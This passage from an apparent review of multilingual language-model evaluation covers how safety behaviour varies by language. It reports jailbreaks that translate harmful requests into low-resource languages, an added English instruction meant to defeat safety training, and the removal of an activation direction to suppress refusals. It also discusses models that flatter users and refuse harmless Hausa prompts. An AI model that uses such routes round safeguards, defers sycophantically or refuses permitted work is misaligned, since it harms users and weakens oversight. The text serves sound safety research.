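In the example, this gives (0.19 − 0.08) ÷ 0.92, or about 12%. But s and f vary from language to language, so someone who reads isiXhosa has to check a sample of answers to estimate them. Chance adds uncertainty even with a perfect detector, since a rate of 12% observed in 100 answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 20%.

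The repetition check in the CaLMQA study isn't equally strict in every language either, because 20 tokens may be about 15 words in English but only two or three words in a language that the tokenizer splits into bytes.

### Judging the content

An answer can pass every surface check and still be wrong, so its content has to be judged separately. Multiple-choice and mathematics questions have known answers, so they need no judge, but they may be a poor measure of how well a model uses a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested six model configurations on contest mathematics translated into other languages. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on English contest mathematics (a correlation of 0.94). It was almost unrelated to users' ratings of the models' answers in several languages on LMArena,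 a public website for comparing chatbots (a correlation of −0.09).

Six configurations are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but the objection is a good one when we compare two models, since one may simply be better at mathematics. It is weaker when we compare one model's scores on the same problems in Swahili and English, because the mathematics is the same.

Native speakers are the best judges of open-ended answers. Arora and colleagues had them rate three models' answers to 20 questions in each of English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi. GPT-4 Turbo received the highest rating for 59% of its answers, Claude 3 Opus for 43% and Mixtral for 15%. The surface checks wouldn't have predicted this order, because Claude had passed them slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo. The best predictors of the ratings were omissions, followed by factual errors, neither of which is a surface failure.

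The type of question also affected the ratings. Claude got the highest rating for 56% of its answers to the culturally neutral questions but only 32% of its answers to the culturally specific ones. A test made up entirely of translated general questions would not have shown that drop.

Each language had only one rater. A low score in Fijian could mean that the answers were bad or that the rater was strict, so Arora and colleagues do not compare languages. More raters for low-resource languages were hard to find, and each question took 20 to 40 minutes.

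Researchers often use a language model as the judge because it is much cheaper than human raters. Song, Jeong and colleagues argue in *MUG-Eval* (2025) that such a judge is only as reliable as its grasp of the language, and that nobody has rigorously validated this approach for low-resource languages. They cite Hada and colleagues (2024), who found model judges less stable and reliable in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A judge's high agreement with human raters in English or German is therefore poor evidence that it can grade an answer in Amharic. A judge that only has to recognise refusals has an easier task, and a later section covers an audit of one.

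The detector arithmetic applies to judges as well. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are bad in both English and isiXhosa, and that a judge catches all of them but also rejects 5% of the good English answers and 20% of the good isiXhosa ones. It will report failure rates of 14.5% in English and 28% in isiXhosa, even though the true rates are equal. A judge that reads isiXhosa poorly may also make the opposite mistake and accept detached text because it is fluent and uses a few words from the question.

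Song and colleagues avoid judges by testing whether two copies of the same model can communicate in the target language. In one task, one copy tries to identify a hidden word by asking the other up to 20 yes-or-no questions, and a simple program checks whether it found the word. In another, one copy describes a short computer program in the target language and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. Across ten low-resource languages, including Amharic and Yoruba, GPT-4o found the word in 44.8% of games, compared with 75.7% in English. It rebuilt 74.7% of the programs, compared with 88.4% in English.

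Performance dropped about twice as much in the word game as in the programming task, so the measured degradation depends heavily on the task. The method still relies on a language detector to check that messages are in the right language, and if the detector wrongly flags a message, the task counts as failed. Because the same model writes and reads every message, it may correctly interpret phrases that would baffle a native speaker.

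### Round-trip translation

Round-trip translation also makes a model read its own output, but the final comparison is between two English texts, so the judge doesn't need to know the low-resource language. Skorobogat and colleagues had each model translate an English text through four other languages in turn and then back into English. They used 200 texts, including research abstracts and slang, on eight routes. The African route went through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

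A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the returned text with the original. It subtracted 1 point for a minor error such as awkward wording, 5 for a major error that changed the meaning, and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented statement:

score = 100 − (minor errors + 5 · major errors + 25 · critical errors)

A single critical error brings a text down to 75, below the usual pass mark of 80, and several can make the score negative. The table gives average scores for five of the 22 model configurations:

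| Model | High-resource routes | Medium-resource routes | African route | South American route | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | 88.9 | 85.1 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.6 | 84.2 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| GLM-5, reasoning | 88.5 | 84.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, chat | 84.6 | 72.9 | 13.6 | −21.0 | −3.7 |

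The top four models are within 4 points of one another on high-resource routes, but on the two low-resource routes Gemini leads the next model by more than 30 points. Severe degradation was therefore still common among strong models in April 2026, though not universal. The study didn't include Anthropic's models or OpenAI's commercial ones, so other models may have done as well as Gemini.

The measured drop in quality depends on the scoring method. When Grok simply rated each text from 0 to 100, Gemini averaged 79.4 on the low-resource routes and Qwen 64.4, half the gap between them under the penalty scores. The penalty scores exaggerate differences because a few disastrous texts can dominate an average. For example, three texts at 90 and one at −50 average only 55. The study's main measure is the share of texts that score at least 80. On the low-resource routes, this was 59.2% for Gemini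 and 32.0% for Gemma, with Qwen third at 28.0%.

Errors also accumulate along a route through four languages. If each of the five translations preserved the meaning of 90% of the texts, independently of the others, only 59% would still have their original meaning at the end, which happens to be Gemini's pass rate. The scores on these routes therefore don't show how good a single translation into Amharic would be, or which language caused the damage. Gemma's pass rate was 60% on the African route but only 4% on the South American one. Quechua and Guarani are the most likely causes, since Gemma handles well-resourced languages well, but the failures could come from either or both. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing the languages separately.

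A good round trip can also hide bad translations along the way:

- Errors can cancel out. If a model always uses the Amharic word for "lentils" to mean "beans", it will turn "beans" into "lentils" and back again, and the English text will be perfect.
- Faults of style can disappear. An Amharic sentence that is stiff or far too informal may become ordinary English on the way back.
- The model may not use the target language at all. Text that stays in Spanish when it should be in Guarani will probably return to English in better shape. The score compares only the English texts, so it can't detect this.

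Skorobogat and colleagues tested for some of these problems with 60 extra texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and shifts in tone. Models ranked almost the same as on the main test (a correlation of 0.95). Checking by hand, they also found that stronger models often kept awkward wording from an intermediate translation instead of repairing it. These results make it less likely that the method hides faults of style, but consistent rankings don't prove that the Amharic was good. The judge's scores agreed closely with user ratings on LMArena (a correlation of 0.94), but that comparison covered only six configurations in seven well-resourced languages. No native speakers checked the Quechua, Guarani or Amharic texts.

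### A minimum protocol

A small study can guard against most of these errors, and the prices that Arora and colleagues paid suggest that it needn't be expensive.

- **Native prompts.** Native speakers write at least 100 prompts in each language, and a person translates them into English for the comparison. Arora and colleagues paid up to $1 for a question with its English translation, so 100 would have cost at most $100.
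- **Separate surface failures.** The results list wrong-language answers, repetition, truncation and service errors separately, and give content scores both for all answers and for those without surface failures. If 40 of 100 answers fail the surface checks and 45 of the other 60 are correct, the model is right 45% of the time overall and 75% of the time when it produces a usable answer.
- **Harmless controls.** Any test of harmful requests includes harmless ones in the same language, with similar topics and lengths. Without them, a model that apologises for not understanding every question in Tswana would look perfectly safe.
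- **Repeated samples.** The model answers each prompt about five times at its normal settings, so that a failure in one answer out of five can be distinguished from one that happens every time. Five answers to one prompt are less informative than answers to five different prompts, so the repeats can't make up for a short list of prompts.
- **A human audit.** Two native speakers independently check a random sample of answers, including some that the detector and the judge accepted. This gives the error rates needed to correct the results, and the raters' disagreements show how far to trust the ratings themselves. Arora and colleagues paid $7.50 for each question with three answers to rate, so two people could check 300 answers for about $1,500.

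## How safety behaviour changes with the language

To compare a model's safety in two languages, researchers give it the same harmful requests in both and sort the answers. Most studies use three labels: harmful, refused, and unclear or irrelevant. Nearly every answer in English is harmful or a refusal, but in some low-resource languages about two thirds are unclear. A model's score in those languages depends heavily on whether the researchers count unclear answers as safe or leave them out.

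### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard English set. They used Google Translate to translate the requests into 12 languages and the answers back into English. GPT-4 engaged with 79% of the requests in low-resource languages but less than 1% in English, a result that later papers often quote.

The 79% doesn't describe any single language. It pools four of them, and a request counts as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one. The table gives results for those four and some of the others, in percent:

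| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Thai | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |

On average, GPT-4 engaged with 35% of the requests in the four low-resource languages, and 43% of its answers were unclear. The pooled figure applies to an attacker who can try several languages, but someone who speaks only Guarani would get a harmful answer to about one request in six.

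If GPT-4 had always engaged with the same requests, the pooled rate would have been 53%, the rate for isiZulu alone. If its successes and failures in the four languages had been independent of one another, the rate would have been 84%:

1 − (1 − 0.531) · (1 − 0.431) · (1 − 0.289) · (1 − 0.160) ≈ 0.84

The actual rate is much closer to 84%. So whether GPT-4 complied with a request in a low-resource language seems to have depended less on the request itself than on how it happened to be translated.

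The unclear answers also affect which language looks safest. GPT-4 engaged with fewer requests in Hmong than in isiZulu, but it refused hardly any in Hmong. It often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering. Excluding the unclear answers, it engaged with 86% of requests in Hmong and 76% in isiZulu. The lower figure for Hmong in the table comes from weak language skills and is little evidence about safety training.

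Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, separated the two problems with two measures:

harmful rate = harmful answers ÷ (harmful answers + refusals)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant answers ÷ all answers)

Researchers translated harmful requests with NLLB, an open translation model, then translated GPT-4's answers back into English and had GPT-4 judge them. They report in their summary that GPT-4 gave harmful content in 35% of cases in low-resource languages and 1% in high-resource ones. Its answers were relevant in 80% and almost 100% of cases, respectively. But their results for the nine low-resource languages average 30% for harmful content and 74% for relevance. The harmful rate ranged from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo.

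The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it overstates how often a user would get harmful content. Of all GPT-4's answers in the low-resource languages, about 22% were harmful, 26% were irrelevant and 52% were refusals. The share of harmful answers was still far higher than in the high-resource languages, where it was under 1%.

### The two conditions of MultiJail

Both of these studies relied on machine translation. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, instead had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, which produced the test set MultiJail. They used the prompts in two conditions. In one, the model saw only the translated prompt. In the other, it also saw an English instruction designed to defeat its safety training. The percentages of unsafe answers for some of the languages were:

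| Language | ChatGPT, prompt only | GPT-4, prompt only | ChatGPT, added instruction | GPT-4, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.95 | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| Italian | 2.86 | 2.54 | 83.17 | 44.44 |
| Vietnamese | 7.94 | 4.76 | 81.27 | 34.29 |
| Thai | 18.10 | 5.08 | 81.90 | 46.67 |
| Bengali | 28.25 | 12.70 | 83.17 | 38.41 |
| Swahili | 7.94 | 6.35 | 83.49 | 43.49 |
| Javanese | 8.57 | 11.43 | 71.43 | 52.38 |

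With the prompt alone, Deng and colleagues found that unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends on Bengali. ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was the same as in Vietnamese, which the study counts as high-resource, and its average for Swahili and Javanese was below its 11.32% rate for medium-resource languages. GPT-4's rates followed the resource tiers more closely. With the added instruction, the differences between tiers were much smaller.

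Yong and colleagues had tested the same version of GPT-4, so the two studies can be checked against each other. The rates are close in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%), Arabic (3.7% and 3.5%) and Chinese (2.7% and 3.5%) but further apart in Thai (10.4% and 5.1%) and Italian (0.6% and 2.5%). The largest gap is only about 5 points, so the much higher rates in isiZulu and Scots Gaelic probably reflect the languages more than the choice of requests. Swahili's share of Common Crawl is about nine times that of isiZulu.

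Careful translation doesn't explain the lower rates in MultiJail either. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

They also trained ChatGPT on 500 examples, 50 in each of ten languages. Three in ten were harmful requests with safe answers, and the rest were ordinary requests. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. The model evidently knew these languages well enough to refuse in them after training on a few examples.

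### Training Llama 2 to refuse

Shen and colleagues had less success with Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model in these languages. They translated a collection of English conversations, with human judgements of which answers were better, into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. One version of the model learned to imitate the good answers. Another went on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second program, the reward model, scores the answers and training favours those with high scores. The table also includes Meta's official chat version, which had far more instruction training. All figures are percentages:

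| Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Trained on good answers | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| The same, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Official chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before safety training, the rate of harmful responses hardly differed between high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because training reduced it more in high-resource languages, even though Shen and colleagues had balanced the amount of data across languages. Training on a single low-resource language didn't lower the rate in any low-resource language, including the one used for training.

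The reward model helps explain why RLHF failed. Given a better and a worse answer, it scored the better one higher 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones. Guessing would give 50%, so in Hausa or Igbo the language model was learning from scores that were close to random.

Shen and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is a shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages. As evidence, they cite ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining in many languages. After the same safety training, its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. But its rate in high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, so the extra text didn't narrow the gap. The machine-translated training data could also contribute, since a reward model can't learn which answer is better if the translation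 has garbled both.

The chat version's harmful rates also need careful interpretation, because almost two thirds of its answers in low-resource languages were irrelevant. Multiplying the harmful and following rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all answers that were harmful: about 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones, the reverse of the usual order. The chat version was less likely to refuse requests it understood in Igbo, but it understood far fewer requests in that language.

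### Newer commercial models

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, May 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. All seven were fairly old by the time the paper appeared. In the part of the study that used translation alone, the models answered MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and the researchers labelled the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

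Marx and Dunaiski used two chi-square tests to check whether the differences between languages were larger than chance would normally produce. The mix of harmful, harmless and unrelated answers clearly differed between languages (χ² = 61.75, p < 0.001). When they merged the harmless and unrelated answers, the difference in harmful answers was not statistically significant (χ² = 8.07, p = 0.089). They conclude that the language affects whether a model writes something irrelevant, but doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful.

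The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second is too strong, because a p-value of 0.089 means only that differences this large would appear about 9% of the time if language had no effect. There are also several reasons to suspect that it does have one:

- The sample was small. Marx and Dunaiski kept only prompts that came through translation and back unusually well, which left 47. A model that gave no harmful answers to 47 prompts could still have a true rate of about 6%, which is close to GPT-4's rate in Swahili in 2023.
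- English had the lowest harmful rate for every model. If language made no difference, this would be unlikely to happen seven times out of seven, although the models saw the same prompts and some rates may have been tied.
- The chi-square test treats all answers as unrelated. A test that compared each prompt with its own translations would be better at detecting a small effect.

Harmful responses in Swahili show no clear decline since 2023, when ChatGPT had a harmful rate of 7.94% on MultiJail with translation alone. Marx and Dunaiski see their results as a sign of progress because they compare them with ChatGPT's 2023 rate of 83.49%, which comes from the MultiJail condition with an added English instruction.

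The better evidence of progress is from isiZulu. GPT-4 engaged with 53% of the isiZulu requests in 2023, whereas neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini exceeded 10% in the newer test. The two sets of requests differ, and the newer one contains only well-translated prompts, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Gemini in four West African languages

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that translated English benchmarks also don't adequately cover harms rooted in local culture. They found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions.

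Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tried to fill this gap with prompts written directly in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Taken at face value, these results are far worse than those of Marx and Dunaiski, who tested two older Gemini models.

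However, LSR has only 14 prompts per language. Five refusals out of 14, roughly the result in Igala, are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 16% to 61%. The difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts, which is too few to support Faruna's claim that refusals become rarer as a language's training data shrinks.

The comparison with English is also unequal, because the English prompts were plain requests while those in the other languages placed the request in a familiar cultural setting. Faruna reports that Gemini usually refused prompts with this kind of setting in English too, but gives no separate figures for them, so the size of the language effect is unknown.

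A third problem is that the program that counted refusals looked for English phrases such as "I cannot". It also counted any answer shorter than 20 words as a refusal, whatever it said. It would therefore count a longer refusal in Yoruba as compliance, and would usually do the same with a longer garbled answer. Marx and Dunaiski, by contrast, counted an answer as harmful only after a person had read it.

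Faruna also proposes a summary measure, Refusal Centroid Drift:

RCD = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

This formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published value is 0.55, which is just the difference between the two rates. As Faruna acknowledges, the measure uses only refusal rates, although its name suggests a shift in the model's internal activations.

Four published examples, one in each non-English language, describe harmful answers from Gemini, so the scoring doesn't entirely explain the problem. But we can't tell from LSR how common such answers are.

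### Why small open models still show large gaps

Progress in commercial models doesn't necessarily carry over to small open models that people can download and run themselves. One reason, suggested by Shen and colleagues' results, is that a small model may have seen too little Igbo or Hausa for safety training in those languages to work. Its developers may also have done little such training. As noted earlier, few developers report safety training in several languages.

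A commercial service can check requests and answers with separate filters, and its operator can update the model at any time. Someone who downloads a small model has to add filters and install newer versions themselves. A low rate of harmful answers from a commercial service therefore doesn't show that the underlying model would refuse harmful requests on its own.

The gap is avoidable, though. Deng and colleagues ran MultiJail on three open models. Vicuna, which had no safety training, gave unsafe answers to 57.17% of the prompts even in English. Llama 2's chat version had the lowest unsafe rate of the three, but many of its answers were invalid and it tended to reply in English. SeaLLM-v2, whose developers had tuned it for Southeast Asian languages, did better in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4. So a small model can be safer than a large one in the languages its developers focus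 on. The next section gives refusal figures for newer open models in 23 languages.

### Agreeing with the user

A model can also fail without receiving a harmful request, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what the user believes whether or not it is true. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The study covers 38 languages and 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each language.

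In each prompt, a user stated an opinion and asked the model to agree. The model didn't write a reply. The researchers supplied two, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining, and calculated the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to each:

S(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Here x is the prompt and y is a reply of N tokens. If the agreeing reply had the higher score, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt. This avoids having to judge badly written Khmer or Lao. The rates were:

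| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

These tiers don't follow the Common Crawl cutoffs. The low-resource tier includes Hindi, Persian and Malay. The zero-shot tier consists of Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which Shah and colleagues describe as almost absent from instruction training.

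Shah and colleagues interpret the rise as a breakdown of safety training that leaves the model siding with the user. But a model that understood neither reply would also appear to become more sycophantic. If it chose at random, it would pick the agreeing reply half the time, and the six rates in the zero-shot tier average 48%. For a model that understands a share u of the prompts and guesses on the rest, the expected rate is:

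rate = u · r + (1 − u) · 50%

where r is its rate on prompts it understands. If Qwen understood a fifth of the zero-shot prompts and kept its high-resource rate of 26.3% on those, its overall rate would be 45.3%, almost exactly the observed figure. Nothing in this calculation assumes that Qwen defers to the user more in Khmer than in English.

The results by topic also fit a loss of understanding. Mistral's rate rose by 28.8 percentage points on safety-critical topics and by 29.0 on neutral ones. Shah and colleagues find it alarming that dangerous topics received no extra protection, but a model that doesn't understand a question about tax evasion can't tell that the question needs more caution than one about diets.

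Guessing alone doesn't explain why three models exceeded 50% in the zero-shot tier and several passed 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. These models must have had some preference for the agreeing replies. That preference may be deference, but it could have a simpler cause. In the English examples that Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing reply begins with "Yes" and reuses several of the user's words. A model can assign a high probability to words it has just seen without understanding them, as it does when it gets stuck repeating itself.

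An experiment could distinguish deference from such a default by offering the same two replies after the user has stated the opposite opinion. If a model prefers a pro-diet reply 60% of the time when the user praises the diet and 10% when the user criticises it, the 50-point difference is deference. If the two figures are 57% and 55%, the model has a default preference that barely depends on the user's opinion. Shah and colleagues report neither this control nor one in which the user gives no opinion. Their study therefore shows that models distinguish the replies less well in these languages, but not that they defer more to the user.

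They also report a strong correlation between sycophancy and fertility in models such as Mistral and Qwen. They take this as a sign that splitting words into many tokens damages safety behaviour. But fertility is also high where training text is scarce, so the correlation can't separate the effects of the two. Their strongest evidence, the low sycophancy rates of Gemma and Sarvam-M in Indian languages, has the same problem, because these models had both suitable tokenizers and more training in those languages.

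A regression in the study adds language family and script to the resource tier, which raises the share of variation explained from 32–72% to 61–91%. This increase is weak evidence that family or script matters, because the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, 13 of which appear only once. A variable for a script with a single language can match that language's rate exactly, whatever the real cause.

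Two volunteers per language checked the translations and agreed with each other 90% of the time, which shows that their ratings were consistent but not that the translations were good.

Sarvam-M's results are good evidence that coverage matters more than size. It was no more sycophantic in the low-resource tier, which consists mostly of Indian languages, than in the high-resource tier. In the zero-shot tier, it was almost as sycophantic as Mistral, a much smaller model.

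### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on most of the tests so far. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested Qwen2.5 7B on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa and 200 harmless ones. Gemini judged the answers.

They also trained four new versions of the model. Two learned to imitate safe answers, one from 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected and one from those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. Each then had a second round of training with DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The refusal rates below are percentages, and the other two columns are scores out of 100:

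| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 examples | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| 10,000 examples | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| 3,000 examples, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 examples, then DPO | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

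The original model's perfect refusal rate is misleading. Gemini labelled each answer to a harmful prompt as either safe or unsafe, so incoherent text counted as a refusal. It also rated 96.2% of these "refusals" as low in language quality. Lemofouet and colleagues found that the model often hadn't engaged with the prompt at all, and they conclude that it seemed safe because it could hardly write Hausa.

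Refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, doesn't reveal the problem. The original model scores 90.4 points, higher than any of the trained versions, even though most of its answers to harmless prompts were useless without being refusals. The published labels don't cover all of these answers. Gemini could label an answer to a harmless prompt as helpful, partly helpful or refused, with half credit for partly helpful answers. If 9.6% of the answers were refusals and the rest were at least partly helpful, the helpfulness score would be at least 45, but it was 25.6. A test that includes harmless prompts therefore has to measure how well the model answers them as well as how often it refuses them.

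Training on 3,000 examples improved the model's Hausa but made it refuse four in ten harmless prompts. The examples came from a safety dataset, so the model may have learned to refuse Hausa prompts in general. Deng and colleagues had mixed in ordinary requests to prevent this kind of overfitting. But adding 7,000 examples from the same source reduced wrongful refusals to 24.5%, so a lack of ordinary requests can't be the only factor.

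Wrongful refusals fell to 11.0% after DPO, and Lemofouet and colleagues credit DPO with teaching the model more precisely when to refuse. But DPO may simply have undone most of the earlier training, along with the wrongful refusals that training had caused. After DPO, both versions were close to the original model on every measure in the table, including its very poor language quality.

Models can also turn down harmless questions because they don't understand them, as Mixtral did when it apologised to speakers of low-resource languages in the CaLMQA study. A program that searches for "sorry" can't distinguish these apologies from overcautious refusals. Fixing the apologies requires training on more text in the language, while fixing overcautious refusals requires more examples of harmless requests with useful answers.

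### Poison mistaken for food

Models sometimes answer when they should apologise instead. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, Inuwa-Dutse (2025) asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, about the health benefits of two products sold in Hausa-speaking areas: *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide, and *shinkafar bera*, a rat poison. The model described both as nutritious. In a survey of 61 people, 98% said the products were toxic, and the rest didn't know them.

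Inuwa-Dutse attributes the answers mainly to insufficient safety training in Hausa. He also describes them as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted, here by putting fluent Hausa ahead of safety and truth. The published transcripts suggest a simpler explanation, that the model didn't know the words and guessed their meanings from the question, which implied that both were good for people. It described *fiya-fiya* as a name for moringa leaves, which are edible, and *shinkafar bera* as a kind of locust, with nutritional values per 100 grams.

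The model also accepted a false premise in a question unrelated to safety. Asked when to plant *taliya* (spaghetti) and *alkaki* (a local cake), it recommended early May for the first and late June for the second. No safety rule would have prevented this answer, so missing safety training can't be the only reason the model accepts false premises.

The study collects examples and gives no failure rates. It also lacks an English comparison that names the chemicals, which would show whether the model could identify them as poisonous. If the model warned about cypermethrin in English but praised *fiya-fiya* in Hausa, the problem would be a failure to connect the Hausa name to the chemical.

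The advice does the same harm to someone who follows it, whatever caused the model to give it. The danger is arguably greater than with many harmful requests, because the person asking has no bad intentions. Training the model to refuse requests for poison in Hausa wouldn't prevent this failure, because the model interpreted the question as one about leaves and locusts. To prevent it, the model would have to either identify the local names correctly or respond that it can't.

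## Why a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it

When gpt-oss-20b praised rat poison, it had apparently mistaken the poison's Hausa name for the name of something edible. A model could also give a dangerous answer after recognising that the request was harmful. The answers alone don't show which happened, but the two cases need different repairs. A model that doesn't recognise the harm has to learn more Hausa, whereas one that does may need only a small adjustment to make it refuse.

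Researchers tell the cases apart by examining the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. In this research, recognition means only that the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ consistently enough for a simple formula to separate them. The model may still be unable to explain why a request is dangerous.

### The refusal gap in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, using Google Translate for the versions not in English. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The refusal rates by model, in percent, were:

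| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

The model matters as much as the language. Gemma refused 86.2% of the harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese.

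GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals, with instructions to count garbled, irrelevant and wrong-language answers as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. Qwen's refusal rate in Amharic was 4.4%, but many of its other answers may have been gibberish rather than harmful help.

People checked the judge's labels on 600 answers in the six low-resource languages. They agreed with 92.5% of the labels, from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili, though they relied partly on machine translations. The judge counted 146 refusals, and the people counted 127. If the judge's error rates were the same for harmful and harmless requests, the correction given earlier for language detectors would leave the refusal rate for harmful requests in these languages at about 45% and lower the rate for harmless requests from 9.8% to about 4%.

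In Swahili, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, the safety classifier Qwen3Guard labelled 12 percentage points more of Qwen's answers to harmless requests as refusals than GPT-4o-mini did. That would cut Qwen's refusal selectivity in those languages from 22 points to about 11. The drop in refusals of harmful requests appears with both judges, but the claim that models still handle harmless requests normally is less certain.

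### The harmfulness direction

To look for recognition, Aziz and colleagues took the activation h(x) at the last token of each request x, in one chosen layer. They averaged these vectors over harmful requests to get μ_H and over harmless ones to get μ_N. The harmfulness direction v is the difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, and the harmfulness score s of a request measures how far its activation lies along that direction:

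v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 6) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request then scores 0.6 · 4 + 0.8 · 6 = 7.2, and the average harmless one scores 2.2. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

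Aziz and colleagues calculated v from all ten high-resource languages together, then tested whether the models use it by removing it from the activations:

h(x) ← h(x) − s(x) · v

Doing this in the most effective layer (15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. AUC measures this separation as the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused, and far above 0.5 in the rest.

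Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the score is above 6. Harmful requests score about 10 in English and about 5 in Swahili, while harmless ones score about 1 in both. The AUC is perfect in both languages because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the model refuses none of the harmful requests in Swahili.

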